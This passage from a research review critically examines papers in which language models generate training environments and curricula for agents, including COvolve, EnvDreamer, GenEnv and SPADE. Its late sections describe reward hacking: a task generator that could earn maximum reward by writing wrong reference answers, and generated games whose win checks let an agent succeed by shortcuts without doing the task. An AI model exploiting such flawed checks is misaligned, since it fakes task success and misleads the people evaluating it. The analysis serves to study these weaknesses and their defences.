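The experiments show the generator's skill more clearly than they show broad ability in the agents. Two language models from 2024 could write varied programs that ran, and agents passed the checks on more than half of the tasks they attempted. The coding mistakes also came from these 2024 models, and current ones could make them at a quite different rate.

The agents acquired skills, since the first policies started from scratch, but each agent was trained on a single task. Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that an agent could handle other tasks, and say that this was not the paper's aim. They suggest training one agent on all the generated environments, but lacked the computing power to try it. An earlier project that trained a general agent this way needed a very wide range of tasks and a lot of computation.

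R2D2's small set of six fixed actions was also a compromise to make learning faster. To show that the method can be used with other robots, the researchers trained Ant, a four-legged robot with eight continuous controls, on several generated tasks. The paper includes pictures of Ant completing tasks, which show that the software can handle another body, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how well the full system works with Ant.

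### Copying, and the limits of one simulator

A language model might be reproducing environments from its training data instead of inventing new ones. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out, but argue that even familiar environments would be useful for open-ended learning. They also report that they searched online and did not find the same environments, and say that longer runs might keep producing new tasks indefinitely. They suggest that a growing archive could lead the model beyond the range of human data, but leave this for future research.

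The first reply is convincing if the purpose is to train agents, since an agent can learn from a task even if someone has thought of it before. The online search is weaker evidence because it would only reveal close copies. Jumping between platforms over lava, dodging balls and leaping over rolling logs are all familiar from games, and the prompt encourages the model to take ideas from video games. The particular combination of obstacles, rules and rewards may be new. A run of 200 tasks is far too short to support claims of endless novelty, especially a run in which every task was assumed to have been learned.

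The researchers suggest reaching Clune's standard of Darwin completeness by letting the model write any code, including code that installs, modifies or creates simulators. This would remove the limits of PyBullet but would also require more capable models.

Such a system would also need a wider range of success checks. Code can easily test whether a robot has crossed a bridge, because the simulator records the robot's position. Faldor and colleagues cite the task of arranging boxes to look like an elephant, which is easy to describe but hard to verify with code. Tasks like that would need the image-based checkers, which were not yet accurate enough for their bridges and staircases.

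## COvolve, SimWorld Studio and EnvDreamer: generated worlds with and without feedback from the agent

OMNI-EPIC normally works as a closed loop, because the tasks it proposes depend on which earlier ones the agents learned. Its 200-task run without agents was an open loop, so it could not show whether feedback leads to better agents. Three systems from 2026 provide some evidence. In COvolve (March), a language model writes each new environment to defeat the current policies. SimWorld Studio (May) makes its 3D scenes harder as the agent improves. EnvDreamer (October) produced 20,000 indoor environments without using any agent's results.

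### COvolve: two designers with opposite goals

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the policies as Python code, so there is no neural network to train. A policy designer and an environment designer play a zero-sum game whose payoff is a policy's success rate in an environment. The policy designer tries to raise it and the environment designer tries to lower it.

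Each round has four steps.

1. GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of the best policy so far. COvolve adds the one that does best in the newest environment to its population of policies.
2. COvolve runs every policy in every environment, 100 times per pair, and records the success rates in a payoff table.
3. It calculates how often to use each policy so that the mix does as well as possible in its worst environment.
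4. GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of the newest environment, guided by the policies in the mix and their weights. COvolve keeps the version where the mix does worst.

Both populations only grow. Old policies stay available, and old environments keep counting in the table.

The third step finds a mixed Nash equilibrium. Here is an invented example with two policies and two mazes.

| | Open maze | Maze with a locked door |
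|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Policy B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent picks policy A with probability *p* at the start of each attempt, and policy B otherwise. Its expected success rates are

open maze: 1.0*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.6*p*

locked door: 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

Raising *p* increases the success rate in the first maze and decreases it in the second, so the lower of the two rates is highest when they are equal. That happens at *p* = 1/3, where both are 0.6. Policy A alone would have a success rate of 0.2 in its worse maze, and policy B alone would have 0.4. If an opponent chose the maze by tossing a coin, any mix of A and B would average 0.6. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The environment designer then has to write a maze where the mix succeeds less than 60% of the time.

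The equilibrium improves the worst case but not the average. Across the two mazes, policy A, policy B and the mix all average 0.6. A mix can never average more than its best single policy, because its average is a weighted average of the individual policies' averages.

### Keeping the environments solvable

A designer that gains whenever the agent fails can gain by building impossible environments. Dennis and colleagues used regret to address this problem. Sygkounas and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.2 predefined helper functions that it was not allowed to change. For mazes, these check that the agent can reach the goal and the keys it needs, and the program redraws an unsolvable layout up to 1,000 times. For navigation in an open arena, they check that the agent's round body fits through the gaps. The driving environments rely more on rules, such as a ban on large vehicles that could block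 the road, and on code that breaks up traffic jams.

These checks test whether a solution exists, but the policy designer may still fail to find it. COvolve has no equivalent of POET's minimum score. The environment designer does best when every policy fails, even if nothing can be learned from the environment. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest using regret to control difficulty in future work.

### Mazes, arenas and city traffic

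The environments became more complex. The mazes began as empty rooms and ended with several locked doors that the agent had to open in the right order. The arenas filled with narrow corridors and dead ends. In CARLA, a driving simulator, traffic became heavier, other cars braked without warning, and parked vehicles narrowed the lane.

Sygkounas and colleagues compared the equilibrium mix with the latest policy alone and with an equal mix of all policies. The latest policy tended to do worse in earlier environments than the equilibrium mix did. In the mazes of the main run, however, the latest policy had the best average of any single policy, so the mix could not have beaten it on that measure. That policy was a route planner based on A*, a standard search algorithm. It searched over the agent's position and direction, the key the agent held and the state of each door, and it replanned after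 every move. Such a general planner has little reason to fail in older, simpler mazes.

The results in unfamiliar environments follow the same pattern.

| Test environment | Latest policy | Equal mix | Equilibrium mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

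The three mazes are standard benchmarks and much easier than the generated ones. The equilibrium outperforms the latest policy only in driving, and that result comes from two runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09.

### Direct attempts at the hardest environment

In another control, GPT-5.2 wrote policies for the hardest environment in each domain without seeing any easier ones first. These policies consistently failed, while the policy mix from the full run had some success. Sygkounas and colleagues conclude that a curriculum is necessary.

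The control may have been too restrictive to support that conclusion. It started from an initial policy and allowed a limited number of revisions. COvolve's policy prompts permit only one structural change per revision, and if the direct attempts followed the same rule, the revisions may have run out before the policy could become a full planner. A fairer test would allow as many revisions as COvolve used over its whole run.

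Language models can sometimes write planners without a curriculum. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write policies as code and revise them after seeing how they performed. These policies matched or beat the best standard reinforcement learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments. In randomly generated grid worlds, the model wrote planning algorithms without being told to, although both its policies and reinforcement learning failed on two of the five grids. The result makes it less certain that COvolve needed to start with easier mazes, though its hardest mazes may be more difficult than these grids.

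Sygkounas and colleagues also trained neural networks directly on some of the mazes and arenas. By the seventh environment, every algorithm they tried had a success rate of 0%. We can learn little about coevolution from these results, because the networks started from random weights and had to learn how to find routes, while GPT-5.2 started with some of that knowledge. The networks may also have been poorly tuned, since PPO succeeded only 12% of the time in the first maze.

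None of these controls isolates the effect of feedback. The versions that used the latest policy or an equal mix also responded to the policies' results. The direct attempts had no curriculum, so they test whether easier environments help, not whether those environments have to respond to the agent. The missing control is one where GPT-5.2 is told to make each environment harder than the last without seeing any policies or scores.

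*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* comes a little closer to testing whether feedback helps. It applies the same kind of game to combinatorial optimization, with one side writing solvers and the other writing problem generators. The resulting solvers consistently beat those that the same program search developed on a fixed set of problems. This suggests that changing the problems helps, but a sequence of problems written without feedback might have helped too.

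### SimWorld Studio: raising the difficulty of 3D scenes

In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent called SimCoder builds 3D scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine, from a written request and sometimes a reference picture. Automatic checks report colliding or floating objects, and a model that can interpret images compares screenshots with the request. SimCoder then corrects the scene and saves useful procedures for later. On nine test scenes, average quality was 0.16 for a plain coding agent, 0.45 with scene-editing tools, 0.55 with the checks added and 0.76 with the saved procedures as well.

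All of that feedback is about the scene. To test feedback from an agent, the researchers had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open language model, navigate to targets in a simulated city. Its weights never changed. Instead, after failed attempts, a language model wrote short rules, such as to stop once the target is less than 1.5 metres away, and added them to the agent's prompt, which could hold up to 30.

The curriculum had eight levels. From the lowest to the highest, the route lengthened from 4–8 metres to 25–35 metres, moving obstacles became more common, and the agent could start facing further away from its goal. The agent made 20 attempts per round for 25 rounds. It moved up a level when its average success over the last five rounds reached a threshold, which fell from 80% at the lowest level to 45% at the highest, and otherwise stayed at the same level.

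On a separate navigation benchmark, the agent succeeded 50% of the time without training, 72% after training at a fixed medium difficulty and 90% after training with the adaptive curriculum. The fixed-difficulty agent stopped improving about halfway through training. The adaptive agent's success rate dropped after each increase in difficulty and then recovered.

The 18-point gap is large, but it may not come from feedback. At the fixed level, the agent always started facing within 60° of its goal. It therefore had less opportunity to learn one of the example rules in *SimWorld Studio*, which is to turn around if the goal is behind it. The agent may have needed a wider range of routes, in any order.

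Training at random levels would help settle this, because it offers the same range without responding to the agent. The researchers list this condition in their setup but give no score for it when they discuss the results. They also do not report how much scores vary between training runs.

The language model contributed little to the adaptation. SimCoder is designed to respond to particular kinds of failure, but in this experiment a fixed rule stepped through eight preset levels. The result is evidence about adaptive difficulty, and a much simpler generator could also adapt difficulty in this way.

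A second experiment measured the effect of variety without feedback. The researchers raised the number of training scenes from 1 to 30 but kept the total at 200 attempts, so any gain could not come from extra practice. Success on new scenes rose by 5.5 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model. The size of this gain is hard to interpret because the published settings limit each attempt to 40 steps of at most 25 cm, or 10 metres in total, while some routes were up to 20 metres long.

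### EnvDreamer: 20,000 environments and no agent in the loop

*EnvDreamer* (Swain, Han and Torralba, 2026) generates homes, offices and single rooms in the same game engine. A language model plans the layout and tasks from a prompt, and a program turns the plan into a scene. Automatic validators then check that the physics is consistent, that the agent can reach what it needs and that the tasks can be completed. About 70% of candidates pass.

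Swain and colleagues write that the system revises scenes using feedback from the simulator, which comes from the validators. No agent's success or failure influenced which environments the system generated. An agent's results matter only later, during training, when good navigation scores unlock more of the existing tasks that involve handling objects.

The main comparison is with ProcTHOR-10K, a set of 10,000 houses that a program assembled from hand-written rules. Swain and colleagues pretrained the same type of neural network on each set for the same number of simulation steps, then trained it further on each benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent. In the first four benchmarks, the agent must find a named type of object.

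| Benchmark | No pretraining | ProcTHOR-10K | EnvDreamer-20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchitecTHOR | 14.3 | 29.8 | 31.2 |
| RoboTHOR | 28.3 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| HM3D | 6.8 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| AI2-iTHOR | 52.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| Rearranging a room | 3.2 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Moving an object with a robot arm | 24.6 | 37.9 | 39.2 |

Pretraining on either set helps a lot. EnvDreamer's advantage over ProcTHOR is only 0.6 to 1.4 points, less than twice the standard deviation between runs on every benchmark. EnvDreamer scores higher in all six comparisons, which is some evidence of a real gain, but it also had twice as many environments.

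EnvDreamer might do worse than ProcTHOR when the number of environments is equal. Swain and colleagues also tested networks without further training on the benchmarks. Networks pretrained on 10,000 EnvDreamer environments scored 27.3% on ArchitecTHOR and 47.2% on RoboTHOR, below the ProcTHOR figures in the table. The comparison is rough because the ProcTHOR networks had further training. But that training seems to have made little difference to EnvDreamer's networks. When pretrained on all 20,000 environments, they scored slightly higher without it on three of the four object-finding benchmarks.

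### How much quantity and validation contribute

Swain and colleagues got their clearest results by varying the number of environments and the validation while keeping the training budget fixed. The results are success rates in percent, without further training on the benchmarks.

| Pretraining environments | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | HM3D | AI2-iTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 validated | 24.2 | 42.1 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
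| 10,000 unvalidated | 23.1 | 40.5 | 7.3 | 68.9 |
| 10,000 validated | 27.3 | 47.2 | 8.4 | 72.6 |
| 20,000 unvalidated | 28.7 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 73.4 |
| 20,000 validated | 32.9 | 56.8 | 9.7 | 76.9 |

More environments improved results on every benchmark, and the gains had not clearly started to shrink by 20,000 environments. The amount of training was the same, so the improvement comes from training in more environments.

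Validating environments helped roughly as much as doubling their number. Swain and colleagues say that validated environments beat twice as many unvalidated ones, which is true of 5,000 against 10,000, but 10,000 validated environments did slightly worse than 20,000 unvalidated ones on all four benchmarks.

Part of the benefit of validation may come from having more valid environments. If 70% of candidates pass, a set of 20,000 unvalidated environments contains about 14,000 that would have passed. The set's scores are within about a point of what we would expect for 14,000 environments, based on the validated results. The shortfall is bigger in the smaller unvalidated set, so faulty environments may also do some harm beyond taking the place of valid ones, perhaps by wasting training time.

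A robot study summarized in *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) also found a large benefit from adding scenes. Increasing the number of generated training scenes from 1 to 50 raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 53.2% to 77.9%. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes shrank from 41.1 points to 2.6, which means success in familiar scenes fell from about 94% to 80%. The robot trained on one scene had apparently overfit to it.

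### Adaptation compared with quantity

Yeo and colleagues argued that diversity without feedback is inefficient. EnvDreamer shows that it can still be effective, since success on RoboTHOR rose by almost 15 points when the number of environments increased from 5,000 to 20,000. It was also slow, since generating 20,000 environments at two to five minutes each takes about 670 to 1,670 hours, not counting the rejected ones. Feedback might achieve the same result with fewer environments, but nobody has tested this on EnvDreamer.

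Of the three papers, only SimWorld Studio tests adaptation with the number of attempts held constant, by comparing adaptive with fixed difficulty. EnvDreamer holds the training budget constant but does not test adaptation, and every version of COvolve adapts, so it has no comparison without adaptation. SimWorld Studio's 18-point gain from adaptive difficulty cannot be compared with the 5.5-point gain from using more scenes, because the two experiments used different models, tests and ways of learning.

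A decisive experiment would use one generator to produce two sets of environments, equal in size and range of difficulty, with feedback from the agent shaping only one of them. Eurekaverse's control, in which the generator receives no training results, comes closest so far, and it suggests that feedback matters most for setting the pace of the curriculum.

Such experiments are difficult in realistic 3D worlds because researchers have only loose control over what the generator produces. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) gives this as a reason for using a simple grid world, where several agents have to find paths across a frozen lake.

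How the feedback is used to choose environments also matters. Yeo and colleagues define the ideal environment as the one that most improves the agent's performance in environments it has not trained on. COvolve chooses the environment where the current policies do worst, and SimWorld Studio waits for the agent to reach a certain success rate. These substitutes take little computation, but neither measures whether training in an environment helps the agent in others. The trial descendants in FCTS came closer to measuring this, but took more computation.

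### Adaptive curricula within a fixed domain

COvolve is the most open-ended of the three, since each environment builds on the one before and there is no final level. But its prompts fix the task. In an arena, the task is always to reach a goal zone, and the model may not add keys or doors. A maze can have at most six doors. The driving environments always use the same car on the same loop of road. COvolve also derives each environment from the latest one, not from older ones in its archive, so its search does not branch as POET's does. It uses the archive to test policies.

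SimWorld Studio's curriculum ends at its eighth level. SimCoder can build a far wider range of places, including a medieval street and a desert village with more than 150 houses, but it built these from requests that people wrote. EnvDreamer can keep producing rooms as long as someone supplies prompts, but its environments do not build on earlier ones, and its tasks take only about 10 to 50 steps.

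Lifting COvolve's restrictions would take more than a change to the prompt. Its maze and arena checks work because the researchers knew in advance that every task would involve reaching a goal. If GPT-5.2 could invent any task, as the model in OMNI-EPIC can, it would also have to write the test of whether the task was possible. An impossible task that passed a faulty test would then count as a win for the environment designer.

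## GenEnv and SPADE: language models trained to design tasks for language-model agents

COvolve prompted its generator but didn't train it, so the generator never got better at writing environments. GenEnv (December 2025) and SPADE (August 2026) train the generator as well as the agent. The generator's reward depends on how the agent does on the tasks it writes, and each update makes the generator more likely to write tasks like the ones that earned the most reward. The agent in both systems is also a language model, so the tasks are questions, text games and requests that call for software tools.

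### GenEnv: aiming for half right

*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One copy is the agent, and the other is called an environment simulator, although it writes whole tasks and does not simulate what happens after each action. It writes variations on tasks from a base set of 544, each with the context the agent needs and a way to check the result, such as a reference answer. The agent attempts these variations and learns from its successes through GRPO.

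The simulator's reward depends on *p*, the share of a batch of variations that the agent solves:

reward = exp(−β × (*p* − 0.5)²)

The constant β sets how quickly the reward falls as *p* moves away from one half. The paper does not give its value, so this example assumes β = 10.

| Batch | Solved | Reward | Used to train the simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 9 of 10 | 0.20 | No |
| Slightly easy | 6 of 10 | 0.90 | Yes |
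| Suitable | 5 of 10 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Too hard | 1 of 10 | 0.20 | No |

The last column comes from a separate filter, which discards any batch where the agent solves less than 40% or more than 60%. GenEnv then fine-tunes the simulator on the remaining tasks, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. With β = 10, the task with the highest reward would get only about 10% more weight than the one with the lowest, so selection would depend mostly on the filter.

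GenEnv's reward ranks tasks in the same order as the learnability score *p*(1 − *p*), because that score equals 1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)². It therefore also favors tasks that depend on chance. It has a new weakness too, because the simulator writes the reference answers as well as the tasks. If the simulator wrote trivial questions and gave half of them wrong reference answers, a competent agent would score 50% and the simulator would earn the maximum reward. Guo and colleagues saw no signs of reward hacking in their training curves, but a curve that settles near 50% would look the same with or without it.

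Estimating *p* from a few attempts also adds noise. The paper proves that the reward will rank tasks correctly given enough attempts. If the agent solves one task half the time and another 80% of the time, the proof requires about 220 attempts at each to guarantee a less than 5% chance of ranking them wrongly. Far fewer would usually be enough in practice.

During training, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 14% to between 40% and 60% and mostly stayed there. Its responses were 49% longer by the sixth epoch, which the paper cites as evidence that the tasks became harder. This evidence is weak, because reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's responses even when the tasks stay the same.

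### GenEnv's gains and its controls

The agent improved on all five benchmarks. The table compares it with the model it started from and with two much larger models that had no GenEnv training.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | GenEnv (7B) | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 14.2 | 54.5 | 63.5 | 65.3 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 7.0 | 41.8 | 35.3 | 5.5 |
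| API-Bank (using software tools) | 61.6 | 79.1 | 54.9 | 74.4 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0 | 76.0 | 69.6 | 77.6 |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 14.3 | 16.6 | 20.5 | 16.5 |
| Average | 33.0 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |

Three other 7B agents, which earlier projects had trained to search or use tools, averaged between 22.3 and 34.7.

The largest gain was 40.3 points on ALFWorld, where Guo and colleagues split each household task into single steps and scored the steps separately. A whole task requires many correct steps in a row, so the agent's success rate on whole tasks could be far lower, and the result does not show that it completes over half of them. The researchers also scored each turn of the BFCL conversations separately.

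GenEnv tests whether training the simulator helps by comparing the full method with a version whose simulator wrote new tasks every epoch but never learned from the results. The full method did 12.3% better. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of feedback, since both versions used the same starting model and kept producing new tasks. It would be stronger with repeated runs, which the paper does not report.

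The claim about data efficiency is harder to accept because it leaves out the tasks the simulator wrote during training. GenEnv scored 0.458 on a validation set, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained on variations that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, had written in advance. Guo and colleagues say that GenEnv used 3.3 times less synthetic data, but that ratio compares the 1,777 Gemini samples with the 544 original tasks. The untrained simulator wrote four variations per prompt in each epoch. At that rate, ten epochs would produce about 21,760 tasks, or 12 times as many as Gemini wrote.

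### SPADE: one model that writes games and plays them

GenEnv's simulator writes variations of existing tasks. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model instead writes complete environments as Python programs, as OMNI-EPIC does. Each program has a function that starts an episode and another that takes the agent's action, updates the hidden state and returns an observation and a reward. The same model serves as the designer, which writes environments, and the agent, which acts in them, with a different prompt for each role. Training in either role updates the weights used for both.

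In the main experiments the environments are text games, and a round goes as follows.

1. The designer receives a document, a target skill such as spatial reasoning, and some earlier environments that proved useful. It writes a game.
2. A program starts the game and tries a few actions. If the game crashes, the designer can try again, up to five attempts in total.
3. The model reads the game's code and writes a hint of a few sentences. Its instructions forbid giving away the exact answer. The agent never sees the code.
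4. The agent plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
5. The agent trains on a set of such games for four training steps, without hints. The designer then gets its reward, and a new set replaces the old one.

Each step uses 24 games, eight for each of three skills, and the skills rotate among six. A full run has 400 steps.

SPADE also has a tool-use setting, where each environment is a simulated service such as a bank or a help desk. A user gives three to five instructions, one at a time, and the agent earns a reward only if it completes them all.

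### Regret measured with a hint

SPADE estimates regret without the second agent that Dennis and colleagues trained. It compares the agent's own scores with and without a hint:

regret = (average score with the hint) − (average score without it)

In a game about probing an optical fibre, the agent averaged 0 without the hint and 1 with it, so the regret was 1. In an audio task, the averages were 0.30 and 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. Regret is zero when the hint makes no difference, either because the agent has already mastered the game or because the game is impossible.

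To guard against impossible problems, *SAGE* instead requires the model that sets a problem to solve it too. The model earns a reward only if it succeeds and a second model fails. The reward is therefore highest for problems the second model never solves, even if that model could learn nothing from them.

Hint-based regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% is a difficulty score much like GenEnv's. This score is highest when the agent wins 40–60% of its games without the hint, and falls to zero once the win rate is 25 percentage points outside that range. For the regret part, SPADE counts negative regret as zero and divides positive regret by 0.15. The invented examples below assume that the regret part is capped at 1 and that the agent is rewarded only for winning a game.

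| Game | Wins without hint | Wins with hint | Regret part (40%) | Difficulty part (60%) | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs the hint | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Won half the time, hint helps | 50% | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Hint-based regret is correctly zero for the coin toss, but the full reward is still higher for it than for a game that the agent could win only with help. Difficulty therefore usually matters more than regret.

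Regret was also a poor signal for the smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It was below zero for long stretches, meaning that the hints made the agent do worse. The difficulty score must have provided most of the guidance at those times, and both models still improved. Liu and colleagues prove that when the designer and agent are in equilibrium, the agent plays every valid environment as well as it can, but they assume that a hint always raises the agent to its best possible score.

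### Documents and memory

A designer that learns only from its own output tends to repeat itself. *SPICE*, an earlier system in which a model writes questions from documents, is based on the argument that a model with no outside input can only pose problems from its own distribution. SPADE therefore gives the designer a new document for each game, drawn from 10,000 documents on mathematics and 5,000 on science. For tool use, it draws from 15,000 code documents.

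A game can be only loosely based on its source document. For example, a web post about a car loan shared with an elderly grandfather became a game about keeping the car after his death, and a textbook problem about an expanding gas became a virtual laboratory.

Without documents, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row between steps 290 and 312, changing little more than the layout. Over the same steps, the full system produced games on subjects including volcanoes, blood disorders and radar.

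The second input is a memory of up to 200 earlier environments, labelled by skill and regret. The designer gets some high-regret environments as examples to vary. This memory resembles POET's archive, but it drops the oldest entries when it is full, so the search cannot return to an early environment that turns out to be useful much later.

The games became better matched to the agent over the run. The share that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to 31%, so most were still too easy or too hard at the end. The share of physics games that gave away the governing formula fell from 25% to 5% late in the run, and games gave partial credit in finer steps. The games stayed about 320 lines long, and their subject matter hardly changed. A simple classifier could barely tell games in the first half of the run from those in the second, scoring 0.551 where 0.5 is chance. SPADE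 kept finding new subjects in its documents, but it showed little sign of the branching growth that Enhanced POET produced.

### Gains over fixed environments

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on games and tested them on eight benchmarks: two years of the AIME mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and four categories of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. They compared SPADE with two sets of environments that do not grow: a fixed pool of games that the same model wrote before training, and RLVE, a set of 400 environments that people wrote. RLVE is a demanding baseline because it adjusts the difficulty of its environments as the model improves. The table shows average scores.

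| Model | Untrained | Fixed pool | RLVE | SPADE | SPADE's lead over RLVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 | 5.3 |

The largest model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. With it, SPADE's biggest lead over RLVE on a single benchmark was 7.5 points, on Reasoning Gym's mathematics puzzles. RLVE did slightly better on the logic puzzles, and it beat SPADE on both years of AIME with the two smaller models.

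SPADE's lead over RLVE appears to grow with model size, partly because training on RLVE lowered the 30B-A3B model's scores on AIME, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The drop was 4.6 points on the 2025 AIME, and together these losses account for about 1.2 points of SPADE's 5.3-point lead at that size. RLVE raised all of these scores for the smaller models.

In the tool-use setting, scores rose on all three benchmarks for every model.

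| Model | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.0 → 32.3 | 31.0 → 34.8 | 48.4 → 57.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 → 41.8 | 26.2 → 29.5 | 60.0 → 69.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0 → 54.7 | 49.0 → 52.6 | 62.0 → 75.9 |

These gains are relative to the same models before this training. The researchers did not also train them on a fixed set of tool-use environments for comparison, and the published systems they cite differ in training data, budget and test conditions. The results therefore show that practice on generated services helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from adapting the services to the agent.

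### Which ingredients matter

Liu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of SPADE, using games and the 30B-A3B model.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Designer rewarded by a form of learning progress | 55.9 |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5, with documents | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
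| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

Each score comes from the version's best checkpoint, chosen by its results on these same benchmarks, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

The learning-progress variant measures progress differently from OMNI. Because a newly written game has no history, Liu and colleagues measured how far the agent's score on it was from the agent's slow-moving average for that skill. If that average is 0.5, a mastered game and an impossible one both get a reward of 0.5, while a game the agent wins half the time gets zero. This can favor the wrong games, yet the variant still achieved 70% of SPADE's gain. The exact reward therefore seems less important than the documents and memory, although regret also affects which games the memory supplies.

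This comparison also replaced the whole reward, including the difficulty score, so the 2.4-point difference may have little to do with hints. A version with the difficulty score alone would show what the hints add, and it would not need the 16 extra plays per game.

The fixed GPT-5.5 pool is a useful control because a stronger model wrote it. Training on it produced about a third of SPADE's gain, and performance peaked at step 175, compared with step 303 for SPADE. SPADE's adaptation may explain the difference, but so may the variety of its games. Liu and colleagues measured the diversity of one fixed pool at 0.12, compared with 0.68 for SPADE's games, on a scale that counts effectively distinct games.

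In the last row of the table, an untrained designer kept writing new games without a memory, and the agent ended up almost ten points worse than it started. The designer's lack of training doesn't by itself explain the drop, because the same untrained model wrote the fixed pool in the main comparison, which raised the agent's score by 1.2 points. The games may have been too hard, since Li and colleagues write that training often becomes unstable when the material is too advanced for the model. Whatever the cause, the 18-point gap between this version and full SPADE probably overstates the value of training the designer.

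### Winning without doing the task

The designer writes the code that determines whether the agent has won a game. If that code contains a shortcut, the agent is rewarded for using it, and training makes the agent more likely to use it again. The SPADE paper includes the full code of three long environments, and all three contain such a shortcut.

In the game about the grandfather's car, which comes from the start of training, the player is meant to investigate the loan, the will and the law over several turns. But the opening menu lets the player talk to the grandfather about transferring the title. Whatever the hidden circumstances, this action marks the title as transferred and wins the game on the first move, even if his will leaves the car to an aunt.

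The gas laboratory comes from step 384, near the end of training, and the paper presents it as an example of how the games developed. The player has to guide a gas through a cycle and find the net change in entropy. The player can win by choosing the first four actions in the opening menu from top to bottom, without calculating anything or knowing any physics.

The third environment is a help desk from step 392 of the tool-use run. Its first instruction is to find all new high-priority tickets. The check only tests whether two such tickets exist, which is already true at the start, so any tool call completes the instruction. The designer's own solution searches for a phrase that matches none of these tickets, gets an empty list and still passes.

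SPADE has several defences. The designer's instructions for tool use forbid checks that are already true at the start and require that the agent be able to discover every value it needs. A program rejects environments whose checks crash on the starting state. A language model then looks for instructions that are impossible or already satisfied. The help-desk task passed all these defences. Liu and colleagues also mention a banking task whose check ignores which account pays an invoice, and they acknowledge that their validation misses such errors.

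The designer's reward also gives some protection. The designer earns nothing for a game once the agent wins it every time by a shortcut, or for a game with a check that nobody can pass. But the reward cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real solution, so a game that the agent wins by a shortcut in half its attempts earns the full reward for difficulty. Since the hint writer reads the code, a hint could also point to the shortcut and increase regret.

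Running the designer's reference solution would test more directly for impossible tasks, and letting a random player try each game would catch some of the easy wins. Dharna and colleagues used a random player this way on their Zelda levels. Neither test would have reliably caught the gas laboratory. Three examples are too few to estimate how common shortcuts are among the 3,310 games in the main run. A language model judged 97–98% of the games to be well-posed, but a game with clear rules and a valid solution can still be won without the intended skill.

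### New skills or better use of old ones

Shortcuts in training do not invalidate the gains on outside benchmarks, because those benchmarks have their own scoring. But training could have produced the gains by bringing out skills the models already had, as well as by teaching new ones.

In GenEnv, much of the gain may come from learning to handle the tests' prompts and answer formats. Llama 3.1 405B scored 5.5% on BFCL, below the untrained 7B model, and GPT-OSS 120B scored 29.6% on Bamboogle, compared with 68% for the 7B model. These large models are unlikely to be worse at the underlying tasks, and more plausibly handled the shared prompts and answer formats badly. If so, a small model could gain dozens of points by learning the format, which would reveal skill it already had.

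SPADE's results also partly fit this explanation. About four-fifths of the 30B-A3B model's average gain came from the Reasoning Gym puzzles, which are closest to its training games. Its AIME scores rose by only 1.3 and 0.9 points. In sample games, the agent at first reasoned at length and could not recover when the game rejected its answer, but by step 300 it gathered evidence before drawing a conclusion. This habit could improve many scores without the model learning any new mathematics or science.

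The gains on science questions (5.4 points) and programming (4.1 points) are better evidence of broader improvement, because the training games did not use those test formats. Some of the science gain may come from the subject matter of the documents, since the gain fell to 1.4 points in the version without them. The hints also make it harder to tell whether the model gained a new ability. The agent can win a high-regret game after reading a hint from the same model, so the model could already produce the key idea when it could see the code. Learning to find that idea without the code could still count as a new skill.

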